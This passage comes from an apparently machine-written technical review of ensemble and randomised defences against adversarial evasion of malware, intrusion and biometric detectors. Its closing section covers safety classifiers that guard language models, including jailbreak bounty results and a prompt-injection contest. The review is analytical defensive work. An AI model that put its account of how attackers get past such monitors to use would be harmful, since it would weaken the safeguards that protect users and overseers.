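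The attacker isn't told that the target switches classifiers, but allows for it by training four different types of surrogate and sending only samples that fool most of them. A second attacker uses no surrogates and repeatedly changes a sample, submitting each version until one gets through. Neither attacker has access to the target's internals. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The transfer averages cover all the attack strategies tested, including older ones that use only neural networks as surrogates.

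| Data | Transfer, average | Transfer, highest | Repeated queries, average | Repeated queries, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older Android apps | 56 | 96.3 | 72 | 99 |
| Android apps from 2017 and 2018 | 50.3 | 96.1 | 90.3 | 100 |
| Windows programs | 12.9 | 42.3 | 69 | 91 |

Rashid and Such calculate transfer rates only from altered samples that had already fooled the surrogates. This excludes malware that the attacker failed to disguise, so the rates overstate the share of all malware that gets through. At a rate of 96 percent, an attacker who first tests samples on the surrogates can expect nearly all of those that pass to fool the target too.

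StratDef was among the hardest to evade. The transfer attack succeeded against it less than 1 percent of the time on the newer Android apps, and repeated queries succeeded about 20 percent of the time on the older ones. This suggests that choosing members by testing them with simulated attacks can produce a detector that also resists a somewhat different attack.

The transfer result is weaker support for StratDef than the query result, because the transfer attack resembled those used to select StratDef's members. The attacker's surrogates were of the same four types that Rashid and Such had used in that selection, and all five methods of attacking them came from the original list of 11. Repeated queries are a more independent test, and StratDef's protection against them was less consistent. On the newer Android apps, they got past it much more often than the transfer attack had.

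Rashid and Such also submitted each successful sample 100 times to see how often it would get through again. On average, samples got past StratDef on 95 percent of attempts for the older Android apps, 65.4 percent for the newer ones and 53 percent for Windows. They got past MTDeep, Morphence and DeepMTD on 100 percent of attempts.

These figures measure how much the random choice contributes to the defence. If a detector switches evenly between two classifiers and a sample fools only one of them, the sample should get through about half the time. An evasion rate of 95 percent means either that StratDef nearly always used the same classifier or that its classifiers shared the weakness. In both cases, not knowing which classifier will process the sample hinders the attacker very little.

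Most of the defences did no better than a single neural network trained on attacked samples. One simple ensemble, which flags a file if any member flags it, did well. No transfer attack on Windows programs got past it, and on the older Android apps it resisted repeated queries about as well as StratDef. But it also raised many false alarms. In the original StratDef experiment, it wrongly flagged up to 25 percent of harmless Android apps, far too many for a detector in daily use.

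### Apollon: learning which detector to use

*Apollon* (Paya, Arroni and colleagues, 2024) addresses intrusion detection, where a classifier predicts from measurements of network traffic whether a connection is part of an attack. Its pool contains five classifiers, all with default settings: a small neural network, a random forest, a decision tree, logistic regression and naive Bayes, which treats each feature as separate evidence. The system sorts traffic into two groups and trains a separate copy of each classifier for each group.

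Apollon chooses among the classifiers with a method for solving multi-armed bandit problems, which are named after a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler wants to play the best machine as often as possible, but can only find out which one is best by trying them. Apollon treats each classifier as a slot machine and each correctly classified connection as a win.

The method keeps two counts for each classifier i, the number of correct answers Sᵢ and the number of wrong ones Fᵢ. For every new connection, it

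1. draws a random number θᵢ for each classifier from the distribution Beta(Sᵢ + 1, Fᵢ + 1), which describes how accurate that classifier plausibly is given its record,
2. uses the classifier with the highest number, and
3. adds one to that classifier's count of correct or wrong answers.

Suppose one classifier has been right 90 times out of 100 and another 8 times out of 10. The first looks better, but the second's accuracy is less certain because its record is shorter, so the random numbers Apollon draws for it vary more. The second classifier gets the higher number, and is therefore given the next connection, about 12 percent of the time. As the records grow, the draws vary less and the method settles on the best classifier. If several classifiers tie, Apollon combines their answers.

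This procedure rewards a classifier for being right on the traffic it has seen. Paya and colleagues trained Apollon without any altered traffic, which they count as an advantage because realistic attacks are hard to collect. But it also means Apollon doesn't select classifiers for resilience. During the attacks, it chose the random forest, or the forest and the decision tree together, on about two thirds of connections, almost exactly as it had on ordinary traffic.

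Paya and colleagues ran three standard attacks, first on each classifier alone and then on Apollon. The table shows the share of attacks that each classifier and Apollon detected.

| Attack | Best single classifier, % | Apollon, % |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates the slope from the classifier's scores | 57.8 (decision tree) | 87.7 |
| Uses only the classifier's decisions | 18.0 (logistic regression) | 52.6 |
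| Trains a neural network to generate disguised traffic | 0 (all five) | 42.5 |

The ranking of the single classifiers again depended heavily on the simulated attack. Logistic regression was the most resilient against the second attack but caught only 4.2 percent of the first, far less than any of the others. The random forest was the best or nearly the best on ordinary traffic but caught nothing in the second attack.

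Apollon's lead is large, but the attack software treated it as one fixed classifier, when each answer might come from a different, randomly chosen member. An attacker might overcome this randomness by averaging over several answers, which worked against randomised image defences. Paya and colleagues stopped the attacks after a set number of rounds and expect that longer attacks would succeed more often.

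An attacker might do more damage by targeting the two classifiers Apollon used most than by attacking for longer. During the second attack, Apollon used the forest alone on about 33 percent of connections and the forest with the tree on about 36 percent. If an attacker trained copies of the forest and the tree and altered traffic until it fooled both, Apollon would miss at least 69 percent of that traffic, instead of 47 percent. This assumes the copies are accurate, which may be hard to achieve.

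Apollon is also worse than its best member on ordinary traffic. Paya and colleagues describe its performance as comparable to that of the other classifiers, but the F1 scores differ widely:

| Dataset | Random forest | Apollon |
|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.999 | 0.770 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.996 | 0.730 |
| CIC-DDoS-2019 | 0.996 | 0.852 |

On the first dataset, Apollon detected 94 percent of attacks. At that detection rate, an F1 score of 0.77 would mean that about a third of its alarms were false, enough for an analyst who has to check every alarm to notice.

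The reported attack figures are also inconsistent. Paya and colleagues say that they tested only on attack traffic, so accuracy should equal the detection rate. Yet in the second test the neural network has an accuracy of 50 percent and a detection rate of zero. Either about half of the test traffic was harmless, or one of the figures is wrong.

### HybridMTD: a vote by a random part of the pool

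*HybridMTD* (2025) trains ten neural networks, draws four at random for each input, and takes their most common answer, breaking ties at random. There are 210 possible groups of four. The networks have different designs, but the pool contains no other kind of algorithm.

The experiment includes KDD, a collection of nearly five million network connections from the late 1990s. In the white-box tests, the attacker knows all ten networks, picks four and alters each connection to fool those four at once. In the transfer test, the attacker knows only which types of network the pool contains and prepares the attack using four networks of their own. The table shows accuracy on KDD.

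| Attack | One fixed network, % | One at random, % | Four at random with a vote, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.88 | 99.82 | 99.82 |
| One step along the slope (FGSM) | 41.42 | 57.40 | 96.43 |
| Several steps (BIM) | 18.38 | 54.71 | 99.28 |
| Changes to the most important features (JSMA) | 6.90 | 35.94 | 59.06 |
| Smallest change that works (C&W) | 11.83 | 79.95 | 97.15 |
| Transfer from other networks | 19.55 | 43.14 | 99.84 |

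If these figures are right, drawing one network at random helps a good deal, and adding a vote helps more. But the comparison in the last row can't be fair. A single network drawn at random was right 43.14 percent of the time, so on average about 4.3 of the ten networks must have classified an altered connection correctly. A random group of four will sometimes contain none of these, and then the vote must be wrong.

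The chance of drawing none of the correct networks is 15 in 210 if four are correct and 5 in 210 if five are. Even in the best case, where every connection has four or five correct networks, the vote could be right at most about 94.3 percent of the time, but the reported figure is 99.84 percent. Either the two policies faced different altered connections or used different pools, or one of the figures is wrong. The figure for the multi-step attack also exceeds its limit, though only by about one percentage point.

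The white-box attacker is also weaker than it could be. It knows all ten networks but attacks only four, because the system uses four at a time. A random group of four has only a 25 in 210 chance of containing at least three of the targeted networks, so if the attack doesn't transfer to the other networks, those will often decide the vote. An attacker with this much knowledge would do better to alter each connection to fool all ten. *HybridMTD* leaves attacks on more of the pool to future work, calling such an attacker unrealistic, but its white-box tests already give the attacker full knowledge of every network.

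There is no test of a fixed vote by all ten networks either, so it's impossible to tell whether the random draw adds anything to the vote.

### Differing from the model the attacker expects

*Omni* (2021) describes an ensemble of models whose settings are far from those of the model the defender expects the attacker to target. In the test, the attacker prepares alterations for that model and doesn't adapt when the defender uses the ensemble instead. The test therefore measures how well attacks transfer to models with different settings, but not how well the ensemble would resist an attacker who targets its members or guesses its settings better than the defender expects.

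Models with very different settings can also share weaknesses. In the transfer experiment by Alevcan and colleagues, the target was a random forest that detects Windows malware. Both attacks were gradient-based, and a random forest has no gradient to follow, so they must have been created using another kind of model. Even so, 52.9 percent of the single-step attacks and 45.2 percent of the multi-step attacks evaded the forest. Switching to a different algorithm stopped only about half of the attacks, and the attacker didn't have to know about the switch.

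An easier way to differ from the model attackers expect is to retrain it from different random starting values. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tests whether a vendor could protect a known model by deploying a retrained version that nobody outside has seen. Attacks transferred to the new version less often but remained effective. Attackers could do almost as well as with direct access to the target if they trained more models of their own and altered files to fool all of them.

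Attackers can use diversity too, as Rashid and Such did with four types of surrogate in their stronger test. A defender who tests only attacks transferred from one surrogate will overestimate how well a hidden or varied pool of classifiers can resist evasion.

### When one faked fingerprint is enough

Biometric login systems have a kind of diversity that malware detectors rarely have. A face and a fingerprint are separate pieces of evidence, and faking one doesn't help fake the other. Developers have often assumed that an impostor would therefore have to fake both.

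Biggio, Fumera and Roli simulated attacks on a face and fingerprint system in the paper that introduced their framework for security evaluation. They set the system to accept 0.1 percent of ordinary impostors, who present their own face and finger. They then simulated impostors with a perfect fake of one trait, which matches as well as the real one would. The system accepted about 10 percent of impostors with a faked face and about 70 percent of those with a faked fingerprint.

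The cause is the rule for combining the two results. For each trait, the system calculates how many times more likely the observed match would be if the person were the real user than if they were an impostor. It multiplies the two ratios and accepts the person if the product is high enough:

L = [p(face | user) / p(face | impostor)] · [p(finger | user) / p(finger | impostor)]

Suppose, with invented figures, that the system accepts anyone with an L of at least 100. The fingerprint reader is very good at telling people apart, so a stranger who fakes a perfect fingerprint match gets a ratio of 10,000 for the finger. Their own face gives a ratio of 1/20, so the product is 500 and the system accepts them. If they fake the face instead, they might get 200 for the face and 1/100 for the finger. The product is then only 2, so the system rejects them.

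The rule's calculation is correct for the impostors its designers had in mind, who don't fake anything. A stranger's real fingerprint almost never matches, so if the fingerprint matches and the face doesn't, bad lighting is the more likely explanation. The rule fails because attackers often fake fingerprints, and faked fingerprints are practically absent from ordinary data.

An attacker gains the most by faking the most reliable trait, because the rule gives it the most influence. If one member of the pool can outweigh the rest, an attacker can evade the whole pool by beating that member alone.

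A stricter rule would require each trait to match on its own. If the two tests are independent, each could accept about 3.2 percent of ordinary impostors and the system would accept 0.1 percent overall, since 0.032 × 0.032 is about 0.001. An impostor who faked either trait perfectly would still have to pass the other test, and would get in at most 3.2 percent of the time. However, the real user would be locked out whenever either reading was poor.

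The same thing can happen in a malware detector that adds or averages its members' scores. A designer can check for it without building a full attack by replacing one member's output on malicious files with the output it gives for harmless ones, counting how many malicious files the system still catches, and repeating this for each member. If the count falls sharply when one member's output is replaced, an attacker can evade the system by fooling that member alone.

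### Did the attacker know about the diversity and adapt to it?

The experiments differ most in what the attacker does about the pool.

| System | What the attacker has | How the attack deals with the pool |
|---|---|---|
| StratDef, original test | Training data and features | Strongest attacker picks existing attacks that evade the members |
| StratDef and three others, later test | Verdicts only, in the tests described above | Fools several types of surrogate first |
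| Apollon | Answers to queries | Treats it as one classifier |
| HybridMTD, white-box tests | All ten networks | Targets four of the ten |
| Omni | The model it presumes the defender uses | Ignores the ensemble |
| Face and fingerprint | A perfect fake of one trait | Relies on the combining rule |

None of these attackers matches the one assumed in the theory of random choice, who knows every member and its probability of being chosen, and finds the alteration most likely to succeed for each input. This attack might not be difficult against StratDef, because its game-based version uses few members against strong attackers, which leaves fewer to fool.

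The largest reported gains come from tests in which the attacker ignored the pool or attacked only part of it. Apollon detected 30 to 43 percentage points more than the best single classifier, and HybridMTD's vote was 52 to 85 points more accurate than a fixed network. StratDef gained at most 2.6 points over the best single models on Android when the attacks were chosen to evade its members. The datasets and attacks differ too much to attribute the whole gap to attackers adapting to the defence, but the image experiments showed the same pattern, with strong results shrinking when attackers targeted the whole ensemble.

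Part of the gap also comes from what each defence was compared with. Apollon was compared with unprotected classifiers by Paya and colleagues, and HybridMTD was too in its own evaluation. Rashid and Such included single models with adversarial training, which matched or nearly matched StratDef and did at least as well as most of the other switching defences. A defender may gain something by switching among unprotected classifiers, but these experiments give little reason to expect that to work better than hardening one of them.

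## Evidence from competitions and products in use

Researchers who test their own pool of classifiers usually design the attacks too, and may miss one that would have beaten it. In competitions and products in use, outsiders choose the attacks. But nobody runs the same contest or product twice, once with several kinds of classifier and once with only one, so any part of a successful system could be the reason for its success.

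### PEberus, the winner of Microsoft's 2020 contest

The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition began in 2019 as a contest for attackers. The organisers added a challenge for defenders in 2020, according to CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes*. Microsoft's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Invites Researchers to Defend and Attack* (2020) invited both machine-learning and security specialists to take part.

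Defenders submitted Windows malware detectors. Each detector had to catch at least 90 percent of ordinary malware, raise false alarms on at most 1 percent of harmless files and classify each file within five seconds. The attackers then had to get 50 malicious programs past the detectors while keeping the programs working. They could submit files and see how the detectors classified them, but knew nothing else about the detectors.

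*Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) describes PEberus, the winning detector, whose parts can each block a file by flagging it.

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Three layout checks | Look for filled gaps, oversized attachments and duplicated sections |
| Four boosted-tree models | Judge expert features, with different features, file contents or training years |
| A fifth boosted-tree model | Counts short byte patterns, and a higher count can only raise its score |
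| Signatures | Apply hand-written rules for known malware families |
| Memory | Blocks files that closely resemble one PEberus has already blocked |

The memory is meant to stop attackers who keep adjusting a blocked file until it gets through. It stores only files that PEberus has classified as malware. Quiring and colleagues considered storing every file, but the organisers might have submitted similar harmless files repeatedly, and the false alarms could have disqualified PEberus.

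Five attackers tried to evade three detectors. Of the altered files that still worked and got past at least one detector, 23 percent evaded PEberus, 58 percent evaded the runner-up and 94 percent evaded a baseline that the organisers supplied. These figures are useful for comparing the detectors, but they don't measure the share of all attempts that succeeded.

Only one team, needforspeed, got all 50 programs past PEberus. The team encrypted the malicious content, and every part of PEberus examines files without running them, so all the parts shared the same weakness. Another attacker used their own certificates to sign the files and succeeded with 18 percent of them. A third added content from harmless programs, guided by an automated search, and never succeeded. If only one of these attackers had tested PEberus, its measured evasion rate would have been anywhere from zero to 100 percent,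 depending on the attacker.

It is hard to say how much of the result is due to diversity. Five of the six classifiers are boosted trees, and the sixth is a set of hand-written rules. The baseline also came from Ember, a public boosted-tree detector, and four of PEberus's models use Ember's features. Little of the 71-point gap can therefore come from using different learning algorithms. Most of it must come from the features, the training data, the layout checks, the memory and the rule that any part can block a file.

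Quiring and colleagues did not measure these parts separately. The attack with harmless content, for example, may have failed because of the layout checks, the byte-pattern model or the models that ignore part of the file. The memory may have contributed little, because attackers tested their files on their own models first, and the leading team made only 741 queries.

Quiring and colleagues used simulated attacks during design to choose features rather than an algorithm. In preliminary tests, an attacker could easily manipulate features from the file header, such as the creation date, so the team removed those features.

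PEberus also shows that blocking a file when any one detector flags it can be practical. An ensemble with that rule raised far too many false alarms in StratDef's laboratory tests, but on files its developers had never seen, PEberus kept false alarms within the contest's 1 percent limit.

### Later contests

The defender challenge ran again in 2021. MRG Effitas (2021), one of the companies involved, said the detector that allowed the fewest evasions would win. Ceschin and Botacin, who had competed as needforspeed in 2020, won the malware attack challenge, according to CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC*. Mosquera, in *amsqr at MLSEC-2021*, describes the runner-up in both the attack and defence challenges as a "defense-in-depth".

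The third-placed detector also combined several classifiers. Its developer, Applebaum, reports in the CactusCon talk announcement *Building and Defending a Machine Learning Malware Classifier* that the ensemble made the main classifier significantly harder to evade, though not impossible, and did better than simple adversarial retraining. In the laboratory, by contrast, single classifiers with heavy adversarial training nearly matched StratDef. Applebaum's comparison suggests that an ensemble can give some protection beyond retraining, but Applebaum was testing their own system.

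Several of the top entries combined different defences. This would be stronger evidence if the weaker entries had relied on a single classifier, but a list of winners doesn't show what the other entries used.

Organisers have since applied the format to language models. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) describes a contest, held from December 2024 to February 2025, in which contestants developed attacks against specific defences meant to stop a language model from following instructions hidden in its input.

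### Layered models in Microsoft's antivirus

Microsoft uses several kinds of classifier in its antivirus product. Parikh, Stewart and Treit of Microsoft described the system at the Black Hat security conference in 2018, using the company's own figures.

They wanted the models to differ in four ways: features, learning algorithms, training data and optimisation settings. The talk lists nine base models, including boosted trees, a random forest, linear models and neural networks. Some use a file's contents, others its behaviour, and one neural network uses what happens when the system runs the file in isolation. Microsoft also lists reputation checks and expert-written rules among the product's defences. This is much closer than PEberus to the variety Hoffman recommends.

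Another model, trained on the base models' outputs, makes the combined decision, a method called stacking. Unlike a majority vote, it can learn which base models to rely on for which files. In one case from the talk, three base models gave a malicious file scores of 0.06, 0.07 and 0.08, and a fourth gave it 0.99. A majority vote would have passed the file, and the average score was only 0.30. One stacked model gave it 0.91 and classified it as malware. Two others gave it 0.27 and 0.84, so the verdict depended on how Microsoft had trained the combination.

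Parikh and colleagues also simulated attacks on the combination and report that it remained robust when one base model was compromised and the false alarm rate was 1 percent. By contrast, faking one trait was often enough to fool the face and fingerprint system that Biggio and colleagues tested. In another test, Microsoft added ten classifiers with random outputs. Detection fell only from 96.2 to 95.8 percent, while false alarms rose from 0.87 to 0.91 percent. The two Microsoft tests don't cover a file that fools several base models at once.

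The stacked models accounted for 12 percent of the threats that Microsoft blocked in the cloud, though another layer might have caught some of these without them. Parikh and colleagues also warn that tests can overstate a detector's performance even without an attacker. On an hour of live data, the ensemble seemed to catch 92.2 percent of malware, but it caught 82.0 percent after they removed features that gave away the correct label.

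The Black Hat talk *Protecting the Protector, Hardening Machine Learning Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) includes one case with real attackers, who sent false reports to corrupt Microsoft's training data. According to Parikh and colleagues, the attackers had guessed the main features that Microsoft relied on. Microsoft added models that used other features, then used the combined models to filter the false reports out of the training data. Using different features helped here, although this was an attack on training rather than an attempt at evasion.

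Running the models in the cloud may also make the product harder to evade, though a single classifier run there would gain the same protection. Attackers can test malware against software on their own computer as often as they like without anyone noticing, but Microsoft can see attempts made against its cloud service.

### Classifiers that harmless content can't fool

From late 2018, Microsoft added a kind of classifier whose resistance to one attack follows from its design. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, had proposed it for malware. A classifier is monotonic if raising any feature can never lower its malice score:

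if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ for every feature i, then f(x) ≤ f(x′)

For a weighted sum, this means no weight is negative, so a spammer can no longer lower a message's score by adding a word like "agenda".

If attackers can only add features, a monotonic classifier catches as much malware under attack as it does otherwise, whatever the attack budget. The defender can establish this without simulating attacks, so there is no risk of overestimating robustness by testing against a weak one. But adding content to a file must not lower the feature values. Quiring and colleagues therefore counted how often each byte pattern occurs instead of measuring its share of the file, which an attacker could lower by adding other content.

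A monotonic classifier can't use evidence that a file is harmless, which makes it less accurate. Microsoft says its monotonic models catch less malware overall than its ordinary ones, so it runs both kinds together. By 2019 it had three monotonic models, and it claims that one of them was blocking malware its other models would have missed, on an average of 200,000 devices a month. This is the closest Microsoft comes to measuring what one model adds to the group. It doesn't give the total number of devices on which it blocked malware or the number of false alarms, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

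The guarantee may not extend to the whole system, either. Suppose an ordinary model and a monotonic model both give a malicious file a score of 0.9, and the system blocks files with an average score of at least 0.6. If added content lowers the ordinary model's score to 0.1, the average falls to 0.5 and the file gets through, although the monotonic model still gives it 0.9. The guarantee holds for the system if the monotonic model can block a file on its own, as in PEberus. Microsoft combines its models by stacking, so the protection depends on how much weight the monotonic models receive.

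Monotonic models don't help if the attacker hides the malicious features instead of adding harmless ones. PEberus contained a monotonic model, and needforspeed still got every program past PEberus.

### The 2019 antivirus bypass

Skylight Cyber bypassed Cylance's antivirus by adding harmless-looking content to malware, which shows what can happen when a product depends too heavily on one model. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) say in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that the weakness involved a list of trusted characteristics, which Cylance had added to prevent false alarms.

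The detector's second component made evasion easier because it could clear a file that the first would have blocked. Adding a component is safer if it can only raise an alarm, though the defender then has to accept more false alarms.

In its account of monotonic models, Microsoft describes a recent attack of the same kind on an unnamed product and says that its own models are key to preventing it. This is a company claim, but the definition of a monotonic model supports it for an individual model. The bypass doesn't prove that a more varied product would have done better. Finding out would require testing the same files on such a product.

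Malware can also evade layered products. Tom's Hardware's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender* (2025) reports that a researcher's AI model produced malware that completely evaded Microsoft Defender for Endpoint about 8 percent of the time.

### Classifiers that protect language models

Companies also use classifiers to stop people from getting dangerous information out of large language models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the AI company Anthropic developed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system combines two kinds of detector.

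The first classifier is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the protected language model's internal signals as that model writes. The second is a separate, smaller language model that reads the conversation. Both were trained on similar examples, but they use different evidence.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the detectors on about 7,000 conversations in which people tried to get such information. They set every detector and combination to refuse 0.1 percent of ordinary conversations. The probe and the small language model together let through substantially fewer attacks than either did alone. Combining two language models of different sizes helped only modestly. The scores of the probe and the small language model were less correlated than those of the two language models.

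This is the clearest evidence from a product that using different kinds of detector helps, because the comparison includes both the single detectors and a less varied pair. Cunningham and colleagues chose each combination's weights to suit the test conversations, which makes the combinations look better than they are. But equal weights did nearly as well when combining the probe and the small language model. A more serious limitation is that the conversations were recorded, so the people in them couldn't adapt to the combination.

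In a separate test, Anthropic offered rewards for getting past four successive systems, and participants could adapt their attacks. The table counts high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Vulnerabilities found | Computing cost, % of previous generation | Refusals in normal use, % |
|---|---|---|---|
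| Previous generation | 13 in 695,000 queries | 100 | 0.073 |
| One classifier reading questions and answers together | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050 |

The last system had the lowest rate, but one vulnerability is too few to show that it is better than the system before it. If both had a true rate of 5 vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, testers would still have about a 48 percent chance of finding no more than one in 198,000 queries. The systems also protected different language models, and Anthropic changed the rewards and questions between tests. The live test therefore can't show how much the probe adds to robustness.

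The savings in computing are clearer. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that a probe needs about 20,000 times less computing per word fragment than even a small separate language model. In normal use, the probe checks every conversation and passes about 5.5 percent on to the second classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. The second classifier doesn't check the other conversations, so the defender has to set the probe to pass on anything even slightly suspicious.

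Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its final system adds about 1 percent to computation, compared with 23.7 percent for the first published version. The refusal rate for harmless requests fell from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. Most of that drop came before the probe was added, and the final system refuses slightly more often than the two systems before it.

Other companies have published similar designs. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's system, in which a fast classifier detects high-risk topics and a second classifier, which uses more compute, examines what the first one flags. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a summary of research from January 2026, describes work at Google DeepMind in which probes trained on short texts failed badly on long ones. A defender who uses a probe to screen every conversation therefore has to test it on conversations of the lengths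 expected in use.

### Whether good system design is enough

Raff and colleagues question whether most organisations need robust models. Such models cost more to train and usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and many attackers have easier options than attacking the model. They propose a break-even calculation like those earlier in this report, but with a separate cost for successful attacks.

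Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and c the cost of a successful attack divided by the cost of an ordinary mistake. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model makes no more mistakes on attacks than on other inputs. Leaving out training costs, the robust model is worthwhile if it loses less accuracy than

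z = cpA / (1 − p + cp)

If the ordinary model is 95 percent accurate, 1 percent of inputs are attacks and all mistakes are equally harmful, the robust model can lose up to 0.95 percentage points of accuracy and still be the better choice. If a successful attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, it can lose up to 8.7 points. The recommendation therefore depends heavily on how harmful a successful attack is, which the defender may find hard to estimate.

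Raff and colleagues suggest making attacks harder through the design of the system rather than through a robust model. An operator can require customers to register, add rules that don't use machine learning, and retrain the model regularly so that prepared attacks stop working. They also recommend having people carefully check a random sample of decisions to estimate how common attacks are.

The 2020 contest supports part of Raff and colleagues' argument. Quiring and colleagues observed that most attackers didn't seem to have targeted the learning system, and the most successful team hid the malicious content. A classifier hardened against small changes to its features might not have stopped that attack, but running the files in isolation might have. PEberus's layout checks and memory are also design measures of the kind Raff and colleagues favour, though how much they contributed to the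 result is unknown.

Microsoft runs its robust monotonic models alongside ordinary ones, which shows that a defender doesn't have to choose between the two. The robust models can miss more malware overall without lowering the product's detection rate, but running both takes more computing and adds false alarms.

Raff and colleagues may also underestimate how well attacks transfer. They cite experiments in which attackers with incomplete knowledge succeeded at most 33 percent of the time. Rashid and Such later measured transfer rates of up to 96 percent against Android malware detectors.

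The argument allows for exceptions, including governments, banks and companies whose models become part of other products. Raff and colleagues count the Cylance bypass as an exception too, because anyone could buy the antivirus and study it at home. They call robust machine learning "one of the only viable options" in that case. Language-model safeguards also seem to be exceptions, since help with a weapon could do far more harm than a wrongly refused question. Anthropic trains its classifiers to resist attack, but it also relies on system design. Testers found vulnerabilities about half as often in a single classifier that read questions and answers together as in the previous generation. Anthropic had not yet added a second kind of detector at that point.
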